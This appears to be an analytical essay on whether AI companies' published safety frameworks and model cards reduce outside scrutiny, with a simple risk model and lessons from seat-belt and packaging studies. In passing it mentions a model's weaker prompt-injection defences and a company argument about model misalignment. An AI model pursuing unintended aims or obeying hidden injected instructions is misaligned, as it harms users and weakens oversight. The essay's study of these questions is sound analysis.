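# Whether published AI safety policies can increase risk by lowering outside vigilance

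## What AI companies publish about safety, and who watches them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish two main kinds of safety document. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and how it will respond to the results. A model card is released with a particular model and describes its tests, known risks and safeguards; longer ones are often called system cards. Companies began publishing frameworks in 2023, though no law required it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most such risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it legally required.

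Regulators, users and researchers may check a company less after reading in its published policies that it has tests and safeguards. If the company's own conduct doesn't improve enough to make up for that, publication raises the risk. Publication could also increase scrutiny, because a written statement of a company's intentions gives outsiders something to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company's original plan included sharing detailed analyses of risk with the public to improve society's oversight.

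### One rule from start to finish

Frameworks differ a good deal in length and detail, but *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) reduces their core to two parts. The company names in advance the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to develop or release without further protection, and it commits to adding that protection or stopping if a model turns out to have them. Each named level of ability is called a capability threshold.

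OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks is a useful example because the company had to apply it in 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Each category has a High threshold and a Critical one. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI is concerned with harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

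Before each release that the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with warning levels it chose beforehand. The testers use the strongest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the results leave doubt, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as attack exercises by human experts or a study by an outside evaluator. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, then judges from all the evidence whether the model has reached the framework's capability threshold. OpenAI concedes that any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

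After a High finding, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release. After a Critical finding, its duty starts during development, when it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, and in April 2025 it had not yet done so. The framework also says that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. This is a stronger condition, but OpenAI again judges whether it has met it.

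OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends a decision, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Outside testers have no vote, and OpenAI brings them in only if it thinks a release warrants outside testing and finds such testing "available and feasible".

OpenAI can also change the rule. It has reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, it must disclose the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. More broadly, OpenAI can revise any part of the framework. In the 2025 version it removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers, and it said it expected to revise the framework again before any of its models reached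 Critical.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose amendments. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board. No outsider has to consent. Anthropic publishes the new text and a log of the differences by the day the changes take effect. The company has issued nine versions since 2023, and some short edits have changed the policy significantly. In May 2025, for example, a revised footnote removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand, according to Anthropic's page of updates (2026).

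OpenAI's cyber rule came into play on 7 August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in its unreleased model Astra. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI formally found in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. It released Astra to the public two days later, 27 days after the first warning. By then the rule had led to announcements and computing overhead that anyone could see, but OpenAI itself judged that the new safeguards were good enough.

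### What a model card adds

Companies publish frameworks describing what they will do with models that mostly do not exist yet, and model cards reporting what they found in existing ones. OpenAI's framework commits it to publish, for each major release, the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for going ahead. If the model is past the High threshold, OpenAI must also describe the safeguards. It may summarise or redact any of this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, is a brief document of this type. It reports the Critical finding, explains in a sentence what the ability is, and states that OpenAI strengthened its protections in response.

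A system card covers a single model, so even a careful reader can miss the company's overall position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a case from November 2026. Anthropic's framework has a threshold that is met when AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In the system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met that threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it disclosed in a prospectus for investors that it had determined the threshold to be met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. But someone who followed Anthropic's model cards and not its securities filings would have misunderstood where the company stood.

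Anthropic has tried to close this sort of gap with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each release. They cover its publicly available models and some that only its staff use. Anthropic has to judge the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a long argument about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic numbers the claims in the argument so that a critic can say which one fails. The public version has redactions.

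### How the practice spread

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave the White House voluntary commitments to test models before release and to report publicly on the models' abilities and limits. The commitments set no thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea of a safety framework to METR itself, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the first example to September 2023, when Anthropic's policy of 19 September appeared. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that policy matched levels of ability with required safeguards and included a commitment to stop developing and releasing models if Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. It nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, according to Eadicicco's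 *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version, which it called "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023), and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. According to Pistillo, the companies committed to assess the risks of their models, define the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable without further measures, and apply those measures. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. By December 2025, METR listed twelve companies with frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

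The twelve policies differed more than their shared label suggests. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. Seven companies said they would test in a way that brings out a model's full abilities. All twelve policies included provisions for updates.

Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions up to April 2026. The three leading developers' frameworks compare as follows.

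| Company | Framework | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | 2, 15 April 2025 (rewrite under way in August 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

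### Governments, customers, researchers and journalists

Outside vigilance is the checking, pressure and precaution that people outside a company apply to it. Governments have the strongest means, since they can pass laws, test models in their own institutes, set minimum safeguards, and delay or forbid a release. California already requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. To use these powers in time, officials need to know what a company has built, including models it has not released. Anthropic has committed to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those of any model it has publicly analysed. An official who relied on published documents would therefore learn of such a model only after Anthropic had made that determination.

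Individual users and business customers can each do less, but there are many of them. A person who doubts a model can check its answers, keep it away from passwords and payment systems, or report a failure. A firm can run its own trials, limit what an AI agent may access, or buy from a competitor. Some safeguards depend on users directly. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that people using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review actions themselves when Astra's safeguards flag them as possible misuse or unauthorised behaviour. Customers can also exert commercial pressure. Amodei, an Anthropic executive with a stake in the matter, gives his impression that when job candidates tell rival firms they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, the rivals grow more interested in it, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

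Customers depend heavily on the model card for information about severe risks. They can test the product they pay for, but OpenAI measures dangerous abilities on a version that almost never refuses, which ordinary customers do not get. They also cannot tell from the product how a company weighed a doubtful result before release.

Researchers and journalists cannot order a company to do anything, but they can find faults, compare what the company wrote with what it did, and tell people with more power. Pistillo collects complaints from researchers who have tried to check frameworks from outside. They say the thresholds are worded too loosely to verify, and the companies' policies differ too much for one to serve as a check on another. The British government has recommended thresholds specific enough that several observers "with access to the same information" would agree on whether a model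 had met them, but outsiders seldom have that information.

Anthropic's policy requires an external review whenever a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions leave out something important to judging the risk. Anthropic selects the reviewers, with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their criticisms, subject to confidentiality. The company also commits to a third-party audit about once a year, which covers whether it followed its main procedures but not whether the outcome was safe. Amodei writes that since the autumn of 2026 Anthropic has worked with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access is meant to resemble an employee's.

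METR's review of the August Risk Report illustrates the value of such access. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that early indicators pointed to AI progress speeding up "by less than a factor of 2". The threshold was 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report, which readers of the public version could not have done. Anthropic's phrase was accurate, but METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. METR could not share everything it saw, because the redactions covered forecasts for future models.

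Journalists more often work from sources the company does not control. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained. To report on a company's internal arrangements, journalists usually need employees who are willing to talk. Anthropic promises in its framework not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

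## The argument premise by premise, with a simple model

The claim that published safety policies can raise risk comes down to a short argument:

1. When a company publishes a safety framework or model card, outsiders check the company less and take fewer precautions.
2. The company's own conduct improves little or not at all.
3. The outsiders' checks and precautions had been preventing harm.
4. Therefore the risk of harm rises.

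People usually make this argument loosely. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, defends such commitments as a first step towards law. One reader commented that they might lull people into a false sense of safety and so do more harm than good. Testing that worry requires comparing outside vigilance when a company publishes its safety policies with what it would be if the same company didn't. Vigilance could grow every year as more people use AI and still be lower than it would have been without the policies.

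### Do outsiders relax?

Researchers can estimate vigilance by counting inspections, bills, independent tests and the limits that users place on AI agents. If publishing safety policies lowers vigilance, the counts for companies that publish should fall relative to those for equally risky companies that don't.

Raw counts of bills or outside tests can overstate vigilance. American states have introduced hundreds of AI bills in a few years, but according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the heaviest proposals for regulating the most advanced models failed, and more moderate ones became law. A tally of independent tests would have included METR's work, but *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a March 2026 essay, quotes an interview in which METR's chief executive said that its work up to then had not provided meaningful oversight. METR had worked under confidentiality agreements and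 had no formal permission to raise an alarm.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies a stricter standard from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must have information about the company's conduct, the company must be obliged to justify itself to a competent body, and that body must be able to impose consequences. A drop in checks that meet this standard would be much better evidence for the argument than a drop in published reviews.

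Even if outside vigilance really fell after companies published safety policies, the policies might not be the cause. On 30 September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation for major AI developers. Six companies had just signed a White House pact on internal controls and independent audits. Voluntary promises may have made the government ease off, but the sequence fits equally well with an administration that never wanted binding rules and found the pact convenient. Records showing that officials dropped planned action because of a company's policy would help distinguish between these explanations. To test the effect on users, researchers could show a model card to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare how much access each half then gives an AI agent.

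Some evidence points the other way, though I would not rely heavily on it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at Simula in Norway, uses the company's own document to criticise it. The researchers found that the Mythos 5 model and its safeguards had become worse at handling self-harm risks and at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that few people really trust the AI industry, which should limit how much its assurances relax them. But researchers who scrutinise system cards are unusually alert readers, and a person can distrust an industry in general while taking fewer precautions with one of its products.

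### Does the company improve enough?

The second premise, that the company improves little, needs a number, because a small improvement may still be enough if outsiders have relaxed even less. The ideal evidence would be the share of dangerous flaws that a company caught before release, measured before and after it adopted a policy. Outsiders can't see the flaws that a company finds and quietly fixes, so researchers rely on what they can observe instead.

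One approach is to read the policy closely for what it obliges the company to do. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) does this and concludes that the public cannot rely on the framework to avoid harm from OpenAI's systems. The paper mentions the Australian Public Service, which increasingly uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, a product built on OpenAI's models. A government office that took the framework as a guarantee would be mistaken. But the analysis establishes only the minimum OpenAI has committed to, and the company could do more.

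Another approach compares promises with public conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies against criteria drawn from the 2023 commitments. Some of the criteria are undemanding, such as the trust and safety requirement that a company empower a team that it explicitly mentions. The scores record activity but don't show whether that activity catches flaws. They also don't measure improvement, since a company might break half its promises and still be more careful than it was before it made any.

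The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear lines of authority. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers also found that four companies had weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments. In symbolic adoption, an organisation adopts a rule on paper while its work stays the same. These findings are evidence of symbolic adoption only if the companies' conduct was as weak as their wording.

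Refuting the premise would take examples of companies doing something expensive that they would not have done without a policy. Even Rost, a severe critic of self-regulation, grants that several companies have delayed or restricted releases after their own tests. But nobody has measured the average effect of the policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the effectiveness of frameworks is uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because the frameworks are recent and no standardised external audit exists.

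### Was the lost checking doing any good?

If inspectors only repeat tests the company has already run, the public loses nothing when they stop. Supporting the third premise therefore requires cases in which outsiders found a serious flaw the company had missed and somebody acted on the finding in time. Evidence that outside checks almost never found anything new would refute the premise.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* is awkward evidence here. The paper, by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that outside testing reassures people and draws effort away from regulation. It also says that, as far as its author knows, no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to block, postpone or constrain a model before release. If that was right, the outside tests of the time were preventing very little, and little would have been lost by stopping them. The harm would have to come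 from the absence of laws that legislators would have passed if testing programmes had not taken up so much attention.

So the dispute is partly about vigilance that never developed. One commenter on the essay thinks existing testing organisations instead make it easier to pass a binding law, because lawmakers only have to make co-operation compulsory. Another credits evaluators with helping to get existing laws passed and implemented. Wildeford makes a similar case for the policies themselves. Airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily before regulators made them law, and courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what its competitors do. On this view, publishing policies increases future vigilance even if it reassures people for a while.

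### A model of the trade-off

The argument has two effects pulling against each other, and a small model helps to compare them. Let p be the chance that a new AI model has a dangerous flaw. Let s be the share of such flaws that the company catches itself, and v the share of the remaining flaws that outsiders catch before they do harm. The risk of harm is then

R = p(1 − s)(1 − v)

If p = 0.10, s = 0.50 and v = 0.40, then 100 of every 1,000 releases have a dangerous flaw. The company catches 50 of these, outsiders catch 20 of the other 50, and the remaining 30 cause harm, so the risk is 3.0%. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI company. The numbers only illustrate how the effects interact.

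| Case | s | v | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company does not publish | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3.0% |
| It publishes and improves slightly; outsiders relax | 0.55 | 0.30 | 3.15% |
| It publishes and improves more; outsiders relax | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.8% |
| It publishes and does not improve; outsiders check more | 0.50 | 0.45 | 2.75% |

In the second row, the company is more careful than before, but the risk still goes up. The share of flaws that get past the company falls by a tenth, from 50% to 45%, but the share of those that also get past outsiders rises by a sixth, from 60% to 70%. The last row shows that publication could also reduce risk without any change inside the company, if it gives outsiders a better idea of where to look.

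The break-even point follows from setting the risk after publication equal to the risk before. Writing s′ and v′ for the new values,

(1 − s′)(1 − v′) = (1 − s)(1 − v)

The chance p cancels, provided publication doesn't change it. The right-hand side is 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. If the company reaches s′ = 0.55, then 1 − v′ = 0.30 / 0.45, or two thirds, so v′ is one third. The share of remaining flaws that outsiders catch can therefore fall from 40% to 33.3% before the risk rises. If that share drops to 30%, the company has to catch at least 57.1% of all flaws to keep the risk from rising.

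Other things being equal, the argument applies most strongly to companies whose own testing was weak to begin with. A company that already catches 90% of its flaws and improves to 95% halves the number that escape, so the risk would fall from 0.6% to 0.5% even if outsiders stopped looking altogether.

R counts every dangerous flaw equally, which is a serious simplification. If outsiders mostly find the less severe flaws, we can infer little about the risk of catastrophe from a drop in v. If they mostly find the worst ones, the figures understate the drop's importance.

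### When outside pressure keeps the company careful

So far the calculation has lowered v while holding s fixed. In practice, outside pressure is one reason companies test carefully. Wildeford argues that a company that makes a voluntary commitment knows the government and the public are watching, and that backsliding can lead to outrage and new rules. He adds that this works only if governments and people pay attention.

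Suppose the company lets s fall by half a point for every point that v falls. In the favourable case above, publication raised s from 0.50 to 0.60 while v fell by ten points. The loss of pressure now lowers s by five points, to 0.55, and the risk is 3.15% instead of 2.8%. To keep the risk from rising overall, publication would have to raise s by about twelve points before this loss is subtracted, rather than seven. If publication does nothing for the company's conduct, s falls to 0.45 and the risk reaches 3.85%.

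The company's safety effort can also depend on outside vigilance. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that models a developer choosing how much safety work to do, describes how work by outsiders may lead the developer to do less of its own. Economists call this crowding out. When outsiders withdraw, the company may take over some of what they did. In the unfavourable case, with s at 0.55 and v at 0.30, an extra 2.5 points of effort by the company would bring the risk back to just under 3.0%. Whether the company does more or less after outsiders withdraw probably depends on what they were doing. Free testing before release can replace a company's own work, whereas the prospect of a fine or a scandal gives the company a reason to do more of it.

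Publication might also change p. *Notes on risk compensation* uses "risk compensation" only for a developer that builds a more capable system because better safety work has made this seem acceptable. If a company with a new framework took on a riskier project, and p rose from 10% to 11%, the favourable case would give 3.08%, slightly worse than not publishing. A framework that led the company to abandon its riskiest projects would lower p instead.

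### How much reassurance is justified

There is nothing wrong with relaxing about a company that has become safer. Reassurance is justified when people reduce their precautions no further than the evidence about the company's conduct warrants. This depends on what they had reason to believe at the time, whether or not they later came to harm.

A published policy gives outsiders little reason to be less vigilant if it is what game theorists call cheap talk. The sender of such a message gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't verify it. An AI company knows more about its test results than its readers do, and it gains customers if they trust it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, treats this kind of situation as a basic obstacle to credibility, because people discount a claim about private information when they know the speaker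 has a motive to slant it.

A company can get round the obstacle with a costly signal. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines this as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it fails to follow through. The centre describes four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
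- Sunk costs fall due at the start, as with large testing facilities.
- Instalment costs come later and continue, as with regular verification.
- Reducible costs are upfront expenses that the sender can recover over time, for instance by investing in models whose workings people can interpret.

However, a costly measure such as a testing laboratory doesn't distinguish careful companies from careless ones if both can afford it. An outside audit whose results the auditor may publish is more informative, because a careless company has more to fear from it.

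Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief, makes this exact. Imagine a reader who thinks it 50% likely that a company is careful. Suppose 95% of careful companies publish a safety policy and 80% of careless ones do too. When the company publishes, the reader's belief should become

(0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54

That is a rise of about four percentage points. The belief should change much more if no policy appears, falling to 20%, because only 5% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones fail to publish. Passing a harder test would be stronger evidence of care than publishing a policy. If 60% of careful companies but only 10% of careless ones accepted an audit with published results, acceptance should raise the belief to about 86%.

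The two models can be combined. Suppose a careful company catches 60% of its flaws and a careless one catches 40%. A reader who thinks the company is equally likely to be either expects s to be 0.50 before publication and about 0.509 after it. By the break-even rule, v may then fall from 40% to about 39% without raising the expected risk above 3.0%. Publication therefore justifies about one percentage point of relaxation in this example, and the ten points in the earlier cases would need much better evidence.

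Laws have since weakened the signal further. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework and follow it, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement (Model Republic, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). If every company has to publish, the reader learns nothing from the fact that one did, and the belief should stay at 50%. The contents can still be informative, and more so now that a company may face legal consequences for ignoring them.

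Whether the contents are enough depends on who vouches for them. Rost contrasts AI companies' policies with a sentencing algorithm whose maker keeps its method secret. Forced disclosure would let any trained reviewer assess the algorithm. But an AI company judges itself by its own standard, so publishing more of its judgements doesn't give outsiders an independent check. I think this is right about a policy on its own but too pessimistic about publication in general. METR's review of Anthropic's August Risk Report gave the public a second opinion, though METR had no power to impose consequences.

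Regulators have limited staff, so watching one company less closely can lower the total risk if it lets them watch a riskier one more closely. Take two companies with p at 0.10, one that catches 80% of its flaws and one that catches 20%. If outsiders catch 40% of what each company misses, the two risks add up to 6.0%. A regulator who shifts ten percentage points of v from the careful company to the careless one lowers the total to 5.4%. If the regulator mistakes one for the other, the same shift raises it to 6.6%. A policy that sounds good but doesn't help regulators tell the two apart makes that mistake more likely.

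### Safetywashing, moral hazard and moral licensing

Safetywashing is misleading presentation, whether or not it makes anyone less vigilant. An essay titled *Safetywashing* proposed the word by analogy with greenwashing, and opens with an oil company that spends far more on advertising a two-acre butterfly preserve than on maintaining it. The essay concedes that greenwashing often does some real good and that some of the people involved sincerely care. A 2024 research paper, also titled *Safetywashing*, applies the term to companies that present gains in a model's general abilities as progress in safety, which they can do by reporting safety scores that rise with ability anyway.

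The Simula analysis shows that safetywashing can occur without lowering vigilance. Its researchers thought that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed, disclosing the regressions quietly beneath a reassuring headline. If they are right, this was at least close to safetywashing, but it did not make them less vigilant because they read past the headline.

Economists use "moral hazard" to mean taking more risk because somebody else will bear the losses, as an insured driver might. An AI company has this problem if it releases a doubtful model knowing that the public would suffer most of the damage. This can happen without a published policy or a deceived reader, but the two problems can make each other worse. Once outsiders relax, a company is less likely to face consequences for its flaws, which is one reason s might fall along with v.

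Moral licensing is the psychological idea that people may feel entitled to do less after doing something good. For example, employees might feel that publishing a framework had fulfilled their duty, and then test less thoroughly. That would lower s even if every outsider remained as watchful as before. The argument here is closer to the lulling effect, Viscusi's term for a drop in precaution among people who overestimate a safety measure, because those people can be the outsiders.

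Two awkward cases test these definitions. In the first, a company writes a sincere and accurate policy, follows it, and raises s from 0.50 to 0.55. Readers are more reassured than they should be, and v drops from 0.40 to 0.30. This isn't safetywashing, because the company has misled nobody, but the risk has still risen to 3.15%, so the argument's conclusion holds. Good intentions don't prevent this, although a company that foresaw the problem could state prominently what its tests can't detect.

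In the other case, a company publishes a policy that it doesn't intend to follow, and nobody believes it. This is safetywashing, or an attempt at it. If outsiders keep checking as before and the company's conduct doesn't change, the risk stays at 3.0%. The low trust that Olson describes makes this case relevant in practice. But disbelief doesn't always protect people. A legislator who thinks the policy is worthless may still cite it as a reason to put off a difficult bill, and a manager may use it to approve a product that colleagues distrust. Either way, people take fewer precautions because of the policy, even though nobody believes it. The first premise therefore has to be about what outsiders do, so surveys of what they believe can't settle whether it is true.

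## Risk compensation and the lulling effect

Since the 1970s, researchers have studied whether people take less care once a safety measure protects them. Most of this work concerns cars, medicine bottles and bicycle helmets. It bears on whether published AI safety policies make outsiders less vigilant, and by how much.

### Peltzman's drivers

Risk compensation means taking less care because a safety measure makes people feel safer. The idea became famous through a 1975 study of American car safety rules by Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the federal government began requiring several safety features in the mid to late 1960s, including seat belts for all occupants, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such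 devices.

Peltzman checked this against death rates. He fitted a statistical model to the rates from the years before the rules, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the number of young drivers. He projected it forward to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. The actual total was about the same. Fewer car occupants had died, but more pedestrians had, and there were more non-fatal accidents. Peltzman concluded that drivers had responded to safer cars by taking more risks, and that this had cancelled almost all of the benefit.

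Peltzman reasoned that drivers want to be safe but also want to arrive quickly. A seat belt makes a crash less dangerous to the driver, so some drivers will hurry more. How much more has to be measured. The engineering figure implies that the devices cut deaths per crash by a sixth, so crashes would have to increase by 20% to cancel the benefit. If they increased by 10%, deaths would still be about 8% lower than without the devices, and drivers would have offset half the benefit. As Econlib explains, Peltzman's theory doesn't require the offset to be complete.

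### Wilde's thermostat

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made the much stronger claim, in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the process to a thermostat. Drivers speed up when the risk feels lower than the level they accept and slow down when it feels higher, until it returns to that level. On this theory, better brakes or wider roads would lower the accident rate only temporarily. A lasting reduction would require changing how much risk people want to take, for instance by rewarding workers for avoiding accidents.

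Wilde's favourite evidence came from Sweden and Iceland, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Serious accidents fell sharply at first, then returned to their previous trend as people found that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. This is good evidence that drivers respond to perceived danger, but it doesn't establish that they always restore the same level of risk. In *Road-accident data*, Shannon found problems with the analysis of American accident figures that Wilde had used to defend the theory.

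Even if Wilde were right, his theory would give limited support to the argument that published safety policies can increase risk. People who returned to their chosen level of risk would cancel out a policy's benefit but end up no worse off than before. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, actual risk can stay above the chosen level only if people consistently underestimate the risk. The argument therefore works only if outsiders overestimate how much a policy protects them, or relax too far for some other reason.

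### What later studies of cars found

Critics soon attacked Peltzman's statistics. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to Peltzman's death rates and proxy measures, and found that a corrected model showed regulation reducing deaths. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that his equations were unstable when reconstructed, a serious defect because the study depended on projecting them forward. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting behaviour.

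Peltzman has accepted much of this. In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He still thinks any regulation produces some offset, and says the continuing debate is about its size in particular cases.

Seat belt laws allow a better test because American states adopted them at different times. Pedestrians and cyclists get no protection from a driver's belt, so if belted drivers become reckless, more people outside the car should die. Cohen and Einav tested this in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, using data from every state for 1983 to 1997. Belt use reduced deaths among car occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among other people. Cohen and Einav also showed that some earlier researchers had gone wrong because people are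 more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which can make belts appear to cause deaths in a simple comparison.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths. Deaths among people outside the car generally did not change, but they rose in some versions of the analysis, including several that gave populous states more weight.

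These results are hard to reconcile with a full offset, but a partial one is still possible. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that seat belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60% in estimates from crash tests and accident reports, but by about 10% in state-level studies. They attribute the difference to methods that ignore how drivers behave and look only at people who crashed.

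Much of that difference arises simply because a law changes the behaviour of only some drivers. Cohen and Einav estimate that a strictly enforced law raises belt use by about 22 percentage points, and average use in states without a law was about 30%. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45%, occupant deaths should then fall by about 11%. Anderson and colleagues found a fall of 5 to 9%, so by this rough calculation between a fifth and just over half of the expected benefit is missing. Risk compensation could account for some of the shortfall. Another possible reason is that cautious people tend to obey the law first, which leaves the drivers most likely to crash still unbelted.

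Drivers seem to offset the full benefit of safety measures in special circumstances. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 did not change the number of driver casualties on average. Racing drivers have far more to gain from speed than commuters do. But Maheshri and Winston also cite work, some of it their own, in which ordinary motorists appeared to cancel the benefit of early airbags and anti-lock brakes.

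### The dispute over child-resistant packaging

In 1972 the American government began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. Aspirin poisonings had already been falling since the 1950s, according to a commentary by FEE, a free-market organisation, so in 1984 the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether the trend changed after the rule began. He found no significant improvement for aspirin. Poisonings of young children from painkillers that the rule did not cover rose from 1.1 per 1,000 in 1971 to 1.5 per 1,000 in 1980. Viscusi attributed roughly half of that increase to parents becoming less careful, which would be about one extra poisoning a year for every 5,000 children.

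Protective caps on medicine bottles were awkward to use, so some parents left them off. Others believed the bottles were "child proof" and put them where children could reach them. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, Viscusi argued that this carelessness had spread to medicines without protective caps. He called this the lulling effect. A driver in Peltzman's theory can judge correctly how much a seat belt protects him and still choose to drive faster, but the parents Viscusi described had overestimated how much the caps would protect their children. People who make that mistake can cause more harm than the device prevents.

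Viscusi acknowledged that he could not separate the rule's exact contribution from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s. One important change was American families' switch from aspirin to acetaminophen. More acetaminophen at home would mean more poisonings even if parents were as careful as before, so the estimate of the lulling effect depends on how well the analysis accounts for sales.

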